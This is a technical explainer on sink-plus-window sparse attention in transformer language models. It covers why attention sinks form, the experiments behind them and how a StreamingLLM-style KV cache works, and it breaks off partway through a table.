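# Sliding-Window Attention with Sink Tokens: Why a Fixed Pattern Extends Context Length but Ignores Content

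## What is a fixed sparse attention pattern?

A fixed sparse attention pattern is a rule, set in advance, that determines which parts of a text a language model can use as it processes each new token (a word or word fragment). The rule depends only on position. A typical one allows the first four tokens of the text and the 1,020 most recent, whatever those tokens are. Researchers first adopted such rules to reduce computation, because attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's large language models, requires much more computation on long text. Since 2023 they have also used them to let trained models process text far longer than anything in their training. The best-known pattern combines a few initial tokens with a sliding window of recent ones. Its names include A-shape, Λ-shaped mask and sliding-window attention with sinks, but "sink-plus-window" describes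 it most plainly.

### Attention in a transformer

A language model predicts one token at a time from the tokens before it. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer.

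To compute attention, a layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of token *i* encodes what that token needs, the key of token *j* encodes what token *j* has to offer, and the value of token *j* is the content that moves if the two match. The score of a pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of *d*, the length of those vectors. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. All weights are then positive and sum to one, and the output for token *i* is the weighted average of the values:

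```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d)  /  Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j
```

Both sums run over the tokens visible to token *i*. If three tokens are visible, with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the token with score 2 is then hidden, the other two scores stay the same, but their weights rise to about 0.73 and 0.27, roughly three times what they were. Hiding a token therefore removes its contribution and also raises the weights of the remaining tokens, which must again sum to one.

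Models that generate text already use a causal mask, which lets token *i* attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets every later token's score to minus infinity, and since *e* to the minus infinity is zero, those tokens get no weight. A fixed sparse pattern works the same way but also masks some earlier tokens.

Each layer runs several attention computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own three matrices, and the layer combines the heads' outputs. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the whole model has 1,024 times as many token pairs as a single head.

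During generation, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and each new token's query is compared with every key in it. Over a text of *n* tokens, that makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 query-key pairs, so the total computation for attention grows quadratically with the length of the text.

The formula above doesn't account for word order, so a model needs some way to encode position. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LM-Infinite* that the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends only on the two original vectors and the distance *i* − *j*. ALiBi (attention with linear biases)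 doesn't change the vectors, but subtracts a penalty *m*(*i* − *j*) from each score, so that weight falls steadily with distance. Both encodings are relative, meaning that position affects the score only through the distance between tokens. However, a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens has never processed tokens 10,000 positions apart.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages their negative logarithms, and takes the exponential of the average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, and nearby text is enough to predict most of them, a model can have a good perplexity and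 still miss a fact it read long ago.

### The sink-plus-window mask

Number the tokens from 1, and say that token *i* "sees" token *j* when the computation for *i* includes the key and value of *j*. For a sink size *s* and a window size *r*, token *i* sees token *j* exactly if

```
j ≤ i   and   ( j ≤ s   or   j > i − r )
```

Yu and Alman (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, define the same mask by what it blocks, namely every pair with *j* > *i* or *s* < *j* ≤ *i* − *r*. The window includes the current token. For ten tokens with *s* = 2 and *r* = 3, with queries as rows and keys as columns, the mask looks like this:

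```
            key j
            1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10
query  1    x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
       2    x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
       3    x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
       4    x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .
       5    x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .
       6    x  x  .  x  x  x  .  .  .  .
       7    x  x  .  .  x  x  x  .  .  .
       8    x  x  .  .  .  x  x  x  .  .
       9    x  x  .  .  .  .  x  x  x  .
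      10    x  x  .  .  .  .  .  x  x  x
```

Up to token 5, the mask changes nothing because *s* + *r* = 5, so each token still sees all earlier ones. A gap opens at token 6 and widens by one token per row, so token 10 no longer sees tokens 3 to 7. The first two columns form a vertical stroke and the recent tokens form a diagonal one. The strokes meet at the top left and spread apart below, like a lopsided A without its crossbar. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls this the A-shape, while Han and colleagues use the Greek capital lambda, Λ. The mask keeps the first two columns because of attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first few) that receive a large share of attention although their content is irrelevant.

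The notation *s* + *r* comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which introduced StreamingLLM. In that paper, 4+1020 means four initial tokens and 1,020 recent ones, or 1,024 visible tokens in all. Other papers count differently. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) writes SWA(*w*, *s*), where *w* includes the sinks, so SWA(512, 4) is 4+508 and SWA(64, 4) is 4+60. The number of initial tokens also varies. StreamingLLM keeps four by default, while *MMInference* (2025), a method for models that process images and video, keeps seven.

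Let *w* = *s* + *r*. With this mask, each of the first *w* tokens attends to itself and all earlier tokens, and each later token attends to exactly *w* tokens. A text of *n* tokens therefore has *nw* − *w*(*w* − 1)/2 attention pairs per head and layer. The table compares this count with that of full attention.

| Text length in tokens | Pairs, full attention | Pairs, 4+1020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
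| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 3,670,528 | 2.3 |
| 32,768 | 536,887,296 | 33,030,656 | 16.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000,500,000 | 1,023,476,224 | 489 |

At 32,768 tokens the mask needs about 16 times fewer pairs. The last token alone needs 1,024 pairs instead of 32,768, a 32-fold saving, but the average is lower because early tokens have fewer previous tokens to skip. Running time does not fall by the same factor, since the network that follows attention in each layer needs as much computation as before. The memory saving matters at least as much in practice. When a model generates text with this mask, its KV cache stops growing at *w* entries.

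### Position chooses the candidates, content sets the weights

A fixed pattern determines only which tokens each token can attend to, and the weights among those tokens still depend on content. In the grid above, token 10 can attend to tokens 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Softmax divides the weight among these five according to how well their keys match token 10's query, exactly as in full attention.

A fixed mask can exclude a token that the model needs. Suppose token 5 is a person's name and the model needs it at token 10. With full attention, the key of token 5 might well get the highest weight. Under the mask, the software never computes its score, even if the name is the only relevant word in the text. Token 10 cannot look up the name directly, though some information about it may still arrive if tokens in between picked it up and relayed it over several layers.

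Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a survey of transformer variants, call this family position-based sparse attention and distinguish it from content-based sparse attention, which chooses the visible tokens based on the input. Later papers make the same distinction with different terms. *INTRA* (2026) separates static from dynamic methods, and Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, separate context-independent from context-dependent ones. Zhan and colleagues write the pattern as a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each query and a column for each key. One can fill in this matrix for a fixed pattern knowing only the length of the text, but a content-based pattern requires the text itself.

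Content-based methods differ mostly in how they find promising keys without scoring them all. Reformer, which Lin and colleagues describe, hashes queries and keys into buckets so that similar vectors tend to share a bucket, and each query attends only within its own. MoBA, as *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) summarizes it, cuts the text into blocks, takes the dot product of the query with the mean of each block's keys, and attends to the blocks that score highest. These searches add computation at run time. A fixed mask needs no search, and its regular shape suits graphics processors.

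In practice, systems can combine fixed and content-based patterns. MInference examines a model's attention heads beforehand and assigns each one a type of pattern. The A-shape type is fixed, but for the other types MInference picks the positions from the input. According to *vAttention* (2025), most of the recent content-based methods start from the sink tokens and the local window, then add selected tokens.

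### From Sparse Transformers to finished models

The idea goes back to *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019), which gave each position *i* a set of visible positions and applied softmax only within that set. It chose the sets so that computation grew with *n*√*n* instead of *n*². In its strided pattern, one head sees the last *l* positions and another sees every *l*-th position, with *l* close to √*n*. This works well for images, where a pixel and the pixel above it are always the same number of steps apart. Text has no such period, so the strided pattern could fail to route information where it was needed. For text, the paper used a variant in which the last few positions of each block act as relays. With blocks of 128 positions and eight relays per block, every position past 128 can see the relays around 120 to 128, and every position past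 256 can also see those around 248 to 256.

Child and colleagues required that information from any position be able to reach any later one within a small, constant number of steps, a requirement that the sink-plus-window pattern drops. They also examined what a 128-layer network with full attention had learned on small images, and were encouraged to find that most layers attended to few positions. But some layers attended globally, and others had positions that became active only for particular inputs. Child and colleagues acknowledged that a predetermined pattern would affect both kinds of layer, so the objection that fixed patterns ignore content was known from the start.

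*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) applied a fixed sparse pattern to long documents. Each token attends to half a window on either side, which is possible because Longformer reads documents whole and can look ahead. It also adds a few global tokens, which exchange attention with every other token. These are chosen by task, such as a special classification token for classification or all the words of the question for question answering. Sink tokens look similar on a diagram, but they sit at the start of the text regardless of the task. They also carry no information back from later tokens, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to any.

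*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) adds random connections to the window and the global tokens. These connections are also fixed, because they are chosen without regard to the tokens' content. In an early test on 512-token inputs, a window alone fell well short of full attention. It scored 76.4 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, while the full-attention model BERT scored 88.5. Random connections alone scored 83.0, and the two together scored 85.1. Global tokens were meant to close the remaining gap, and Zaheer and colleagues supported their use with proofs about what such patterns can compute in principle.

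All these models were trained with their patterns, so their weights could adjust to them. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues and Han and colleagues instead took models already trained with full attention, such as Llama-2 and MPT-7B, and imposed the sink-plus-window mask without changing any weights. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this the main division among structured patterns, separating those that designers prescribe before training from those that researchers discover afterwards in a trained model. They describe the 2023 rules as "globally fixed rather than content-selected". They also warn that removing connections changes the set over which softmax normalizes, and so changes a computation the model learned with all connections present, as the small example with scores 2, 1 and 0 shows.

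### Two meanings of "handling long text"

The purpose of sparse attention had also changed. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) observes that earlier work aimed to reduce the computation needed for long sequences, but only at lengths seen in training. The 2023 work aimed at length extrapolation, which means keeping prediction quality stable on text longer than the training length. This is separate from context use, which means finding information anywhere in the text and using it.

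Xiao and colleagues distinguish length extrapolation from extending the context window and from making better use of long text, and they warn that progress on one need not bring progress on the others. They place StreamingLLM in the first category and write that it does not enlarge the model's window or improve its memory. For example, a model reading a novel with a 4+1020 mask may predict the next word as well on page 300 as on page 3, because the last thousand tokens, some 750 English words, usually suffice for that. But if it is asked on page 300 for the name of an innkeeper who appears only on page 10, the name lies far outside the mask.

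The two abilities also call for different tests. Perplexity over a long book measures the first, and needle tests, in which researchers hide a fact in long filler text and then ask the model for it, measure the second. LM-Infinite, a system by Han and colleagues, uses a fixed mask with a small, optional content-based addition that brings back the few tokens from the middle of the text with the highest attention scores. They found that the model did not need those tokens for good perplexity or fluent generation, but that adding them substantially improved results on tasks whose answers lie in the middle.

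## What is an attention sink, and why do models break without it?

An attention sink is a token that receives heavy attention even though its content is irrelevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, require both conditions because a relevant token may receive heavy attention for good reason. In most language models the sink is the first token, whatever that token is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the observation to 2019, when researchers reported "null attention" and "no-op" patterns in earlier transformers. Sinks became a practical problem in 2023, when Xiao and colleagues ran trained models with a plain sliding window and found that some collapsed.

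### Perplexity with and without the first tokens

On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a plain window of the latest 1,024 tokens (0+1024). With a mask that kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 (4+1020), also 1,024 tokens in total, its perplexity was 5.40. By the last chapter, those four tokens are tens of thousands of tokens back, and their content has no bearing on the next word.

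Perplexity spikes when the text outgrows the window and the first token drops out of view. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model needs the meaning of the opening words or depends on whatever tokens occupy the opening positions. They replaced the first four tokens with line breaks and kept those in view instead. Perplexity was 5.60, so nearly all of the benefit of keeping the opening tokens comes from their position.

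They then varied the number of initial tokens in four models, on 400,000 tokens of concatenated books. The total number of visible tokens stays fixed in each row.

| Model | Visible tokens | 0 initial | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
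| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

The damage varies widely between models. Compared with the four-token setting, a plain window multiplies Llama-2's perplexity by about 350 and MPT's by about 31, while Falcon's rises by 48% and Pythia's by 79%. The claim that models break without the first token is therefore true of Llama-2 and MPT but exaggerated for Falcon and Pythia, which clearly lose quality but do not collapse.

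The usual recipe of four initial tokens is also based on one row of this table, the one for Llama-2, which keeps improving up to four. Falcon, MPT and Pythia recover completely with a single token and gain nothing from more. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token. Llama-2's training data did include a start marker before each paragraph, but the developers cut the text into chunks afterwards, so each chunk began with a more or less random token. This may explain Llama-2, but Xiao and colleagues offer it as a general explanation, and it does not account for the three models that need only one token.

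### What removing the sink does to the weights

Much of the damage from losing the sink comes from the softmax formula. Suppose that, for some query, the sink has a score of 8 and each of 1,020 recent tokens has a score of 0. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981 and *e*⁰ is 1, the total is 2,981 + 1,020 = 4,001. The sink gets 2,981/4,001, or 74.5% of the weight, and each recent token gets 1/4,001, about 0.025%. If the sink leaves the window, the total falls to 1,020 and each recent token's weight rises to 1/1,020, about 0.098%, which is 3.9 times its previous value.

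In general, removing a token that held a share *p* of the weight multiplies all the other weights by 1/(1 − *p*). The factor is 2 for a sink with half the weight, 10 for one with 90% and 100 for one with 99%. The head still attends to the remaining tokens in the same proportions, but its output becomes too large. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, removing the sink in the example raises the output from about a quarter of the average of the recent values to the full average. The layer adds this oversized result to the token's vector, and the same thing happens in many other heads. In Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 short sentences, Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token in every layer after the first two.

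When a sliding window moves past the first token of the text, the oldest token still in the window does not take over as the sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models with a sliding window and found a sink on the first token of the text but none on the first token of each later window. They report the same for Mistral-7B, which its developers also trained with a sliding window. This is probably because the oldest token in the window still had predecessors to attend to when the model computed its key and value. That would also explain why a much slower method works well, in which the software recomputes all the keys and values in the window at each step. The oldest token then has no predecessors, so it can serve as a sink.

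Han and colleagues give a different explanation for why the plain window fails. They projected Llama-2's second-layer outputs for the first 4,096 tokens of 32 texts onto a plane. The first 25 or so positions formed two tight clusters far from all the rest. Attention can only average the values in view, so without the initial tokens its output cannot reach the region their values occupy. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those seen in training. Consistent with this, they found that keeping anywhere from 5 to 100 initial tokens worked about equally well, while keeping none substantially hurt performance.

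Xiao and colleagues argue that the sink matters because of the weight it takes from other tokens, while Han and colleagues argue that its value vector matters too. Measurements by Gu and colleagues favor the first explanation. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's hidden vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its value vectors are much shorter than average, so a head that loses the sink loses a vector close to zero. The explanations overlap, though. Without a near-zero vector to average in, the head can no longer reach small outputs, which fits Han and colleagues' argument and also follows from the larger weights on the remaining tokens.

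### How common sinks are

For each attention head, Gu and colleagues average the weight that all tokens of a 64-token text give to the first token. They call a head a sink head if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the percentage of such heads in the model. They measure this rate on ordinary text, on random tokens and on a single token repeated throughout.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
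|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Random tokens have no meaning to attend to, yet the sink persists with little loss in the Llama models, which agrees with the line-break test. The zeros in the last column don't contradict this. Gu and colleagues prove that in models with relative position encoding, a run of identical tokens at the start produces identical hidden vectors. Each of these tokens then looks like a first token, so the attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so its first token remains distinguishable. The four line breaks in the 2023 experiment were also a run of identical tokens, so all four could probably share the role of sink.

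Sinks arise early in ordinary training. In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw them appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had sinks. Later training to follow instructions barely changed how often sinks appeared. With too little training data, no sink formed.

The location of the sink also depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues put a fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved there. When they filled the first two positions with random tokens, it moved to the second, which had a sink rate of 14.1% against 2.0% for the first. This complicates Xiao and colleagues' explanation that the sink forms on the first token because every later token can see it. Every token except the first can also see the second, so visibility can explain why sinks form near the beginning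 but hardly why they usually form on the first token.

### Softmax needs somewhere to put the weight

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head whose query matches nothing in view must still distribute its full weight over the visible tokens and write their average into the current token's vector. The most widely accepted explanation, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, is that models learn to put the surplus weight on a token where it does little harm.

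Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. They also removed the division by the total, so all weights could be small at once. The sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss on held-out text, where lower is better, went from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but restored the division, so the weights again summed to one, the sink rate rose to 30.2%. These two runs are the best evidence that the normalization is responsible, since the models differ in little else. In larger models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with the unnormalized sigmoid. The sigmoid's loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07. Because unnormalized sigmoid weights have no fixed sum, the researchers had to rescale them afterwards to measure the sink rate.

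Based on the same experiments, Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, meaning a constant extra key that is present whatever the input. They gave each head such a key as a learned parameter and fixed its value at zero, so softmax could put weight on it without adding anything to the output. In the resulting model, 73.3% of heads used this key as a sink, none used the first token, and the loss was 3.72, practically the same as before. When they added a learned value without a key, the sink stayed on the first token.

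They then gave the slot's value a fixed nonzero length and increased it. The slot was still the sink in 70.0% of heads at length 1, 44.4% at length 5, and 1.5% at length 20, where 25.9% of heads had gone back to the first token. The loss hardly changed. Heads use the slot only while attending to it barely changes the output. In a normal model, the first token meets this condition because its value vectors are short. Its keys are also short, so it gets high scores because they point in roughly the same direction as most queries.

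### A way for a head to do nothing

If a sink lets a head contribute nothing, the head can act on only some inputs. Barbero and colleagues show an example in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. One head there attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, a special marker at the beginning of the text. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head changes almost nothing when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

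Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned this behavior into a task and proved that softmax attention can solve it only with a sink. Each input begins with a start token, and one later token at a random position carries a trigger flag. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all vectors from the second token through the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. For one-layer models, the paper proves that as the worst-case error goes to zero, the attention weight on the start token goes to one at every non-trigger position, except on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small total probability.

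The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives noticeable weight to a content token at some ordinary position. The output there must be close to zero, so that token's value vector must be too. But a token has the same value vector whichever later token attends to it, so this one would also contribute almost nothing at the trigger. Two inputs that differ only in that token would then give nearly the same output, although their correct averages differ. The start token can receive the weight instead, because the average leaves it out and its value vector can safely be zero. Ran-Milo notes that the argument covers any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a key never raises the weight of another.

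The task does not require a sink with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to exactly zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. When one-layer models were trained on 16-token inputs, the softmax model put almost all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

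The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions, and one head in a trained four-layer model had none. The task is also artificial, and Ran-Milo leaves open which other tasks force a sink. The proof shows that some sinks are unavoidable in softmax models, but not that this is why 90% of the heads in Llama-2 have one.

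Evidence from larger models supports this. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The baseline had a sink rate of 46.0% and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a gate to each head, a multiplier computed from the token's current vector that can scale the head's output to zero, cut the sink rate to 6.4% and left perplexity at 10.1. Gates that could not react to the current vector, because they were constant or depended only on position or on the token's initial embedding, left the sink rate between 31% and 44%. So the heads stopped using the first token once they had another way to switch off in response to the input. By this reasoning, a model with gates that react to the current vector should also tolerate a plain window better than Llama-2 does.

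These explanations are compatible. Normalization creates the problem of surplus weight, the key bias with a small value solves it, and models use that bias to switch heads off. Ran-Milo's proof connects all three, though only for one kind of task.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have a more general benefit, which is to slow what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and repeated mixing tends to make them alike. With enough layers or enough text, the vectors can become so similar that the model loses the distinctions it needs. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token adds little to this mixing.

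They measure mixing by how much a small change in token *i* at the input alters the vector of token *j* after the last layer. Their bound on this sensitivity is a sum over all paths information can take from *i* to *j*, one step per layer. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, summed over heads, with an allowance for the direct connection that carries a token's own vector forward. In the earlier example, the sink made every other weight 3.9 times smaller, so a path with three attention steps would contribute about 60 times less. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the input may alter them too.

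To test this directly, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the other tokens' vectors changed in every layer. Without the start token, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. The bound also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, with a stricter threshold of 0.8 in place of 0.3, the sink rate was 46.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% for 70 billion and 78.3% for 405 billion. This fits the prediction, but the three models may differ in other respects, and Barbero and colleagues have to assume that their training was similar.

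They also trained a model of 120 million parameters with a start token always in first place. Removing this token afterwards lowered the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity of about 15 before and 1,900 after). The failure is similar in size to that of Llama-2 with a plain window. It shows that a model can depend heavily on its sink, but it does not favor over-mixing over the other explanations, because the larger weights on the remaining tokens would also be expected to cause a failure. A model trained without a fixed start token did equally well with or without one at the front, and used whichever token came first as its sink.

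Barbero and colleagues go further and suggest that sinks may be necessary for learning from long text. Gated and sigmoid models reach similar losses without sinks, which is evidence against that claim. Sinks could still be beneficial, because a gate that switches off a head also prevents mixing, so sinks and gates may protect the model in different ways.

If sinks defend against over-mixing, longer training texts should produce more of them, but findings conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths, with 5 billion tokens in total for each. They found essentially no sinks at a length of 128 tokens, and more at greater lengths until the rate leveled off. Sun and colleagues varied which positions in each text counted toward the training loss of their 7-billion-parameter models, and came to the opposite conclusion.

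| Positions counted | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The maximum length made little difference, but sinks almost vanished when the early positions no longer counted. Sun and colleagues conclude that models learn sinks for predictions from short context, where a head that needs only nearby words uses the first token to ignore everything else. The two sets of numbers overlap less than the conclusions suggest, because Barbero and colleagues found the steep drop at 128 tokens, which is shorter than any length in the other experiment, and both groups saw the rate level off. But over-mixing doesn't explain why a model that learns only from long contexts would have almost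 no sinks. The larger experiment is therefore evidence against over-mixing as the main cause, and the benefit that Barbero and colleagues measured in Gemma may be a side effect.

### Sinks and massive activations

In most language models, the first token's hidden vector also contains a few very large values, called massive activations. By a common threshold, an activation is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about whether one causes the other.

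Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that massive activations help cause the sink. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, unaveraged. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, and averages vary less than the vectors they combine, so the first token is an outlier from the first layer on. In Llama-2-7B, the small network that follows attention contains a few neurons with very large weights that respond strongly to this outlier and hardly at all to other tokens. One of them feeds mainly into coordinate 2533 of the token's vector, and that coordinate reaches 263 times the average magnitude. Before the next attention step, the model rescales each vector to a standard length. The first token's vector then consists almost entirely of that one coordinate, so its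 key is nearly the same for any text, and in many heads the queries align with it.

Li and colleagues tested the chain by creating new sinks. When they blocked token 10 from attending to anything before it, later tokens began to treat it as a sink. The same happened when they amplified its deviation from the average output, but not when they multiplied its whole output by the same factor. This explains why sinks land on the first token, which visibility left open, because the first token has no earlier tokens to average over. It also fits the repeated-token result, since averaging identical vectors does not make them less extreme. Li and colleagues call their explanation complementary to the softmax one, which addresses why sinks exist.

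Sun and colleagues agree about much of the mechanism in existing models. They found that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary develop massive activations when placed first. This explains why line breaks worked as well as the book's own opening words. But they argue that sinks do not depend on massive activations. To separate the two, they changed how their 7-billion-parameter models rescale vectors.

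| Rescaling | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each step | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each step, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each number squashed separately (DynamicTanh) | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation shrank by a factor of 7 to 41, but the sinks remained. Conversely, in the runs that counted only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the sink rate dropped to 13.0%. Gu and colleagues had already found a hint that the two can occur separately, since their models with an extra key had strong sinks on that key and no massive activations.

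According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), Chen and colleagues proposed that massive activations arise during training in response to sinks, rather than the other way around. A token that many later tokens attend to receives training signals, called gradients, from all of them. The rescaling step shrinks a gradient in proportion to the size of the vector, so a very large vector keeps these gradients from overwhelming the sink. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient that flows through the values, massive activations disappeared but sinks persisted. McClendon and colleagues add that the gradient depends on the vector's overall size, not on any single coordinate. The largest coordinates vary between training runs, and three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common.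 The size of the activations depends strongly on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero.

Most of this evidence is compatible. Li and colleagues intervened in trained models and found that, in Llama-2 and Llama-3, the right kind of outlier is enough to produce a sink. Sun and colleagues trained new models and found that those without such outliers form sinks in another way. So massive activations are the usual route to a sink in Llama-style models, but they aren't required.

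Studies still disagree on whether rescaling attention output removes sinks. Li and colleagues trained models of 152 million parameters in which each head rescales its output before the layer combines the heads. Sinks largely disappeared, which they attribute to the first token no longer being an outlier, and the held-out loss improved from 2.78 to 2.74 on average over four runs. Sun and colleagues also rescaled the output of each attention step, slightly later in the computation, but kept nearly all their sinks. The models differ in size by a factor of almost 50, and Li and colleagues name a test at billions of parameters as the next step.

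## How does a sink-plus-window cache run, step by step?

A model trained with full attention needs its sink at every step, so the software that runs it must never delete the sink's keys and values. Xiao and colleagues ensure this in StreamingLLM by dividing the KV cache into two parts. One part holds the first *s* tokens and never changes once it is full. The other is a queue of the *r* most recent tokens, where each new token replaces the oldest. Every layer has its own cache, and all layers delete the same token at the same step.

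### One token at a time

For a single attention head, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
sinks, recent = [], []            # each entry is a key and a value

for each new token x:
    q, k, v = query, key and value of x
    if length(sinks) < s:
        add (k, v) to sinks
    else:
        if length(recent) == r:
            delete the oldest entry of recent
        add (k, v) to recent

    cache    = sinks followed by recent
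    p        = length(cache) - 1              # position of x, from 0
    score[m] = rotate(q, p) · rotate(key[m], m) / √d     for m = 0 ... p
    output   = Σ_m softmax(score)[m] · value[m]
```

Until the text has more than *s* + *r* tokens, the software deletes nothing, and the output is the same as with full attention. After that, each new token requires one deletion, one addition and *s* + *r* comparisons, however long the text is.

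Xiao and colleagues illustrate the method with a cache that keeps four initial tokens and four recent ones, including the current token. They number tokens from 0. The table follows this 4+4 cache from the step at which it fills up.

| New token | Token deleted | Tokens in view |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
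| 10 | 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Deleting a token permanently removes its key and value from every layer. Some information about token 5 may survive in the upper layers' entries for tokens 6, 7 and 8, because the model computed those entries while it could still attend to token 5.

### Closing the gap in positions

When token 9 arrives, the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, with a gap where tokens 4 and 5 were. The gap grows by one token at each step. If the tokens kept their original positions, the sinks would be almost a million positions away by token 1,000,000, and models work poorly at distances that did not occur in training. StreamingLLM therefore numbers the entries by their place in the cache. Tokens 0 to 3 keep positions 0 to 3, tokens 6, 7 and 8 get positions 4, 5 and 6, and token 9 gets position 7.

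This leaves the distances between recent tokens unchanged. For example, token 9 is still three places after token 6. Only the distances to the sinks shrink. The table compares these distances with the true ones and with those in LM-Infinite, which solves the same problem differently. The last row assumes a training length of 4.

| Distance from token 9 to token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
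| True distance | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
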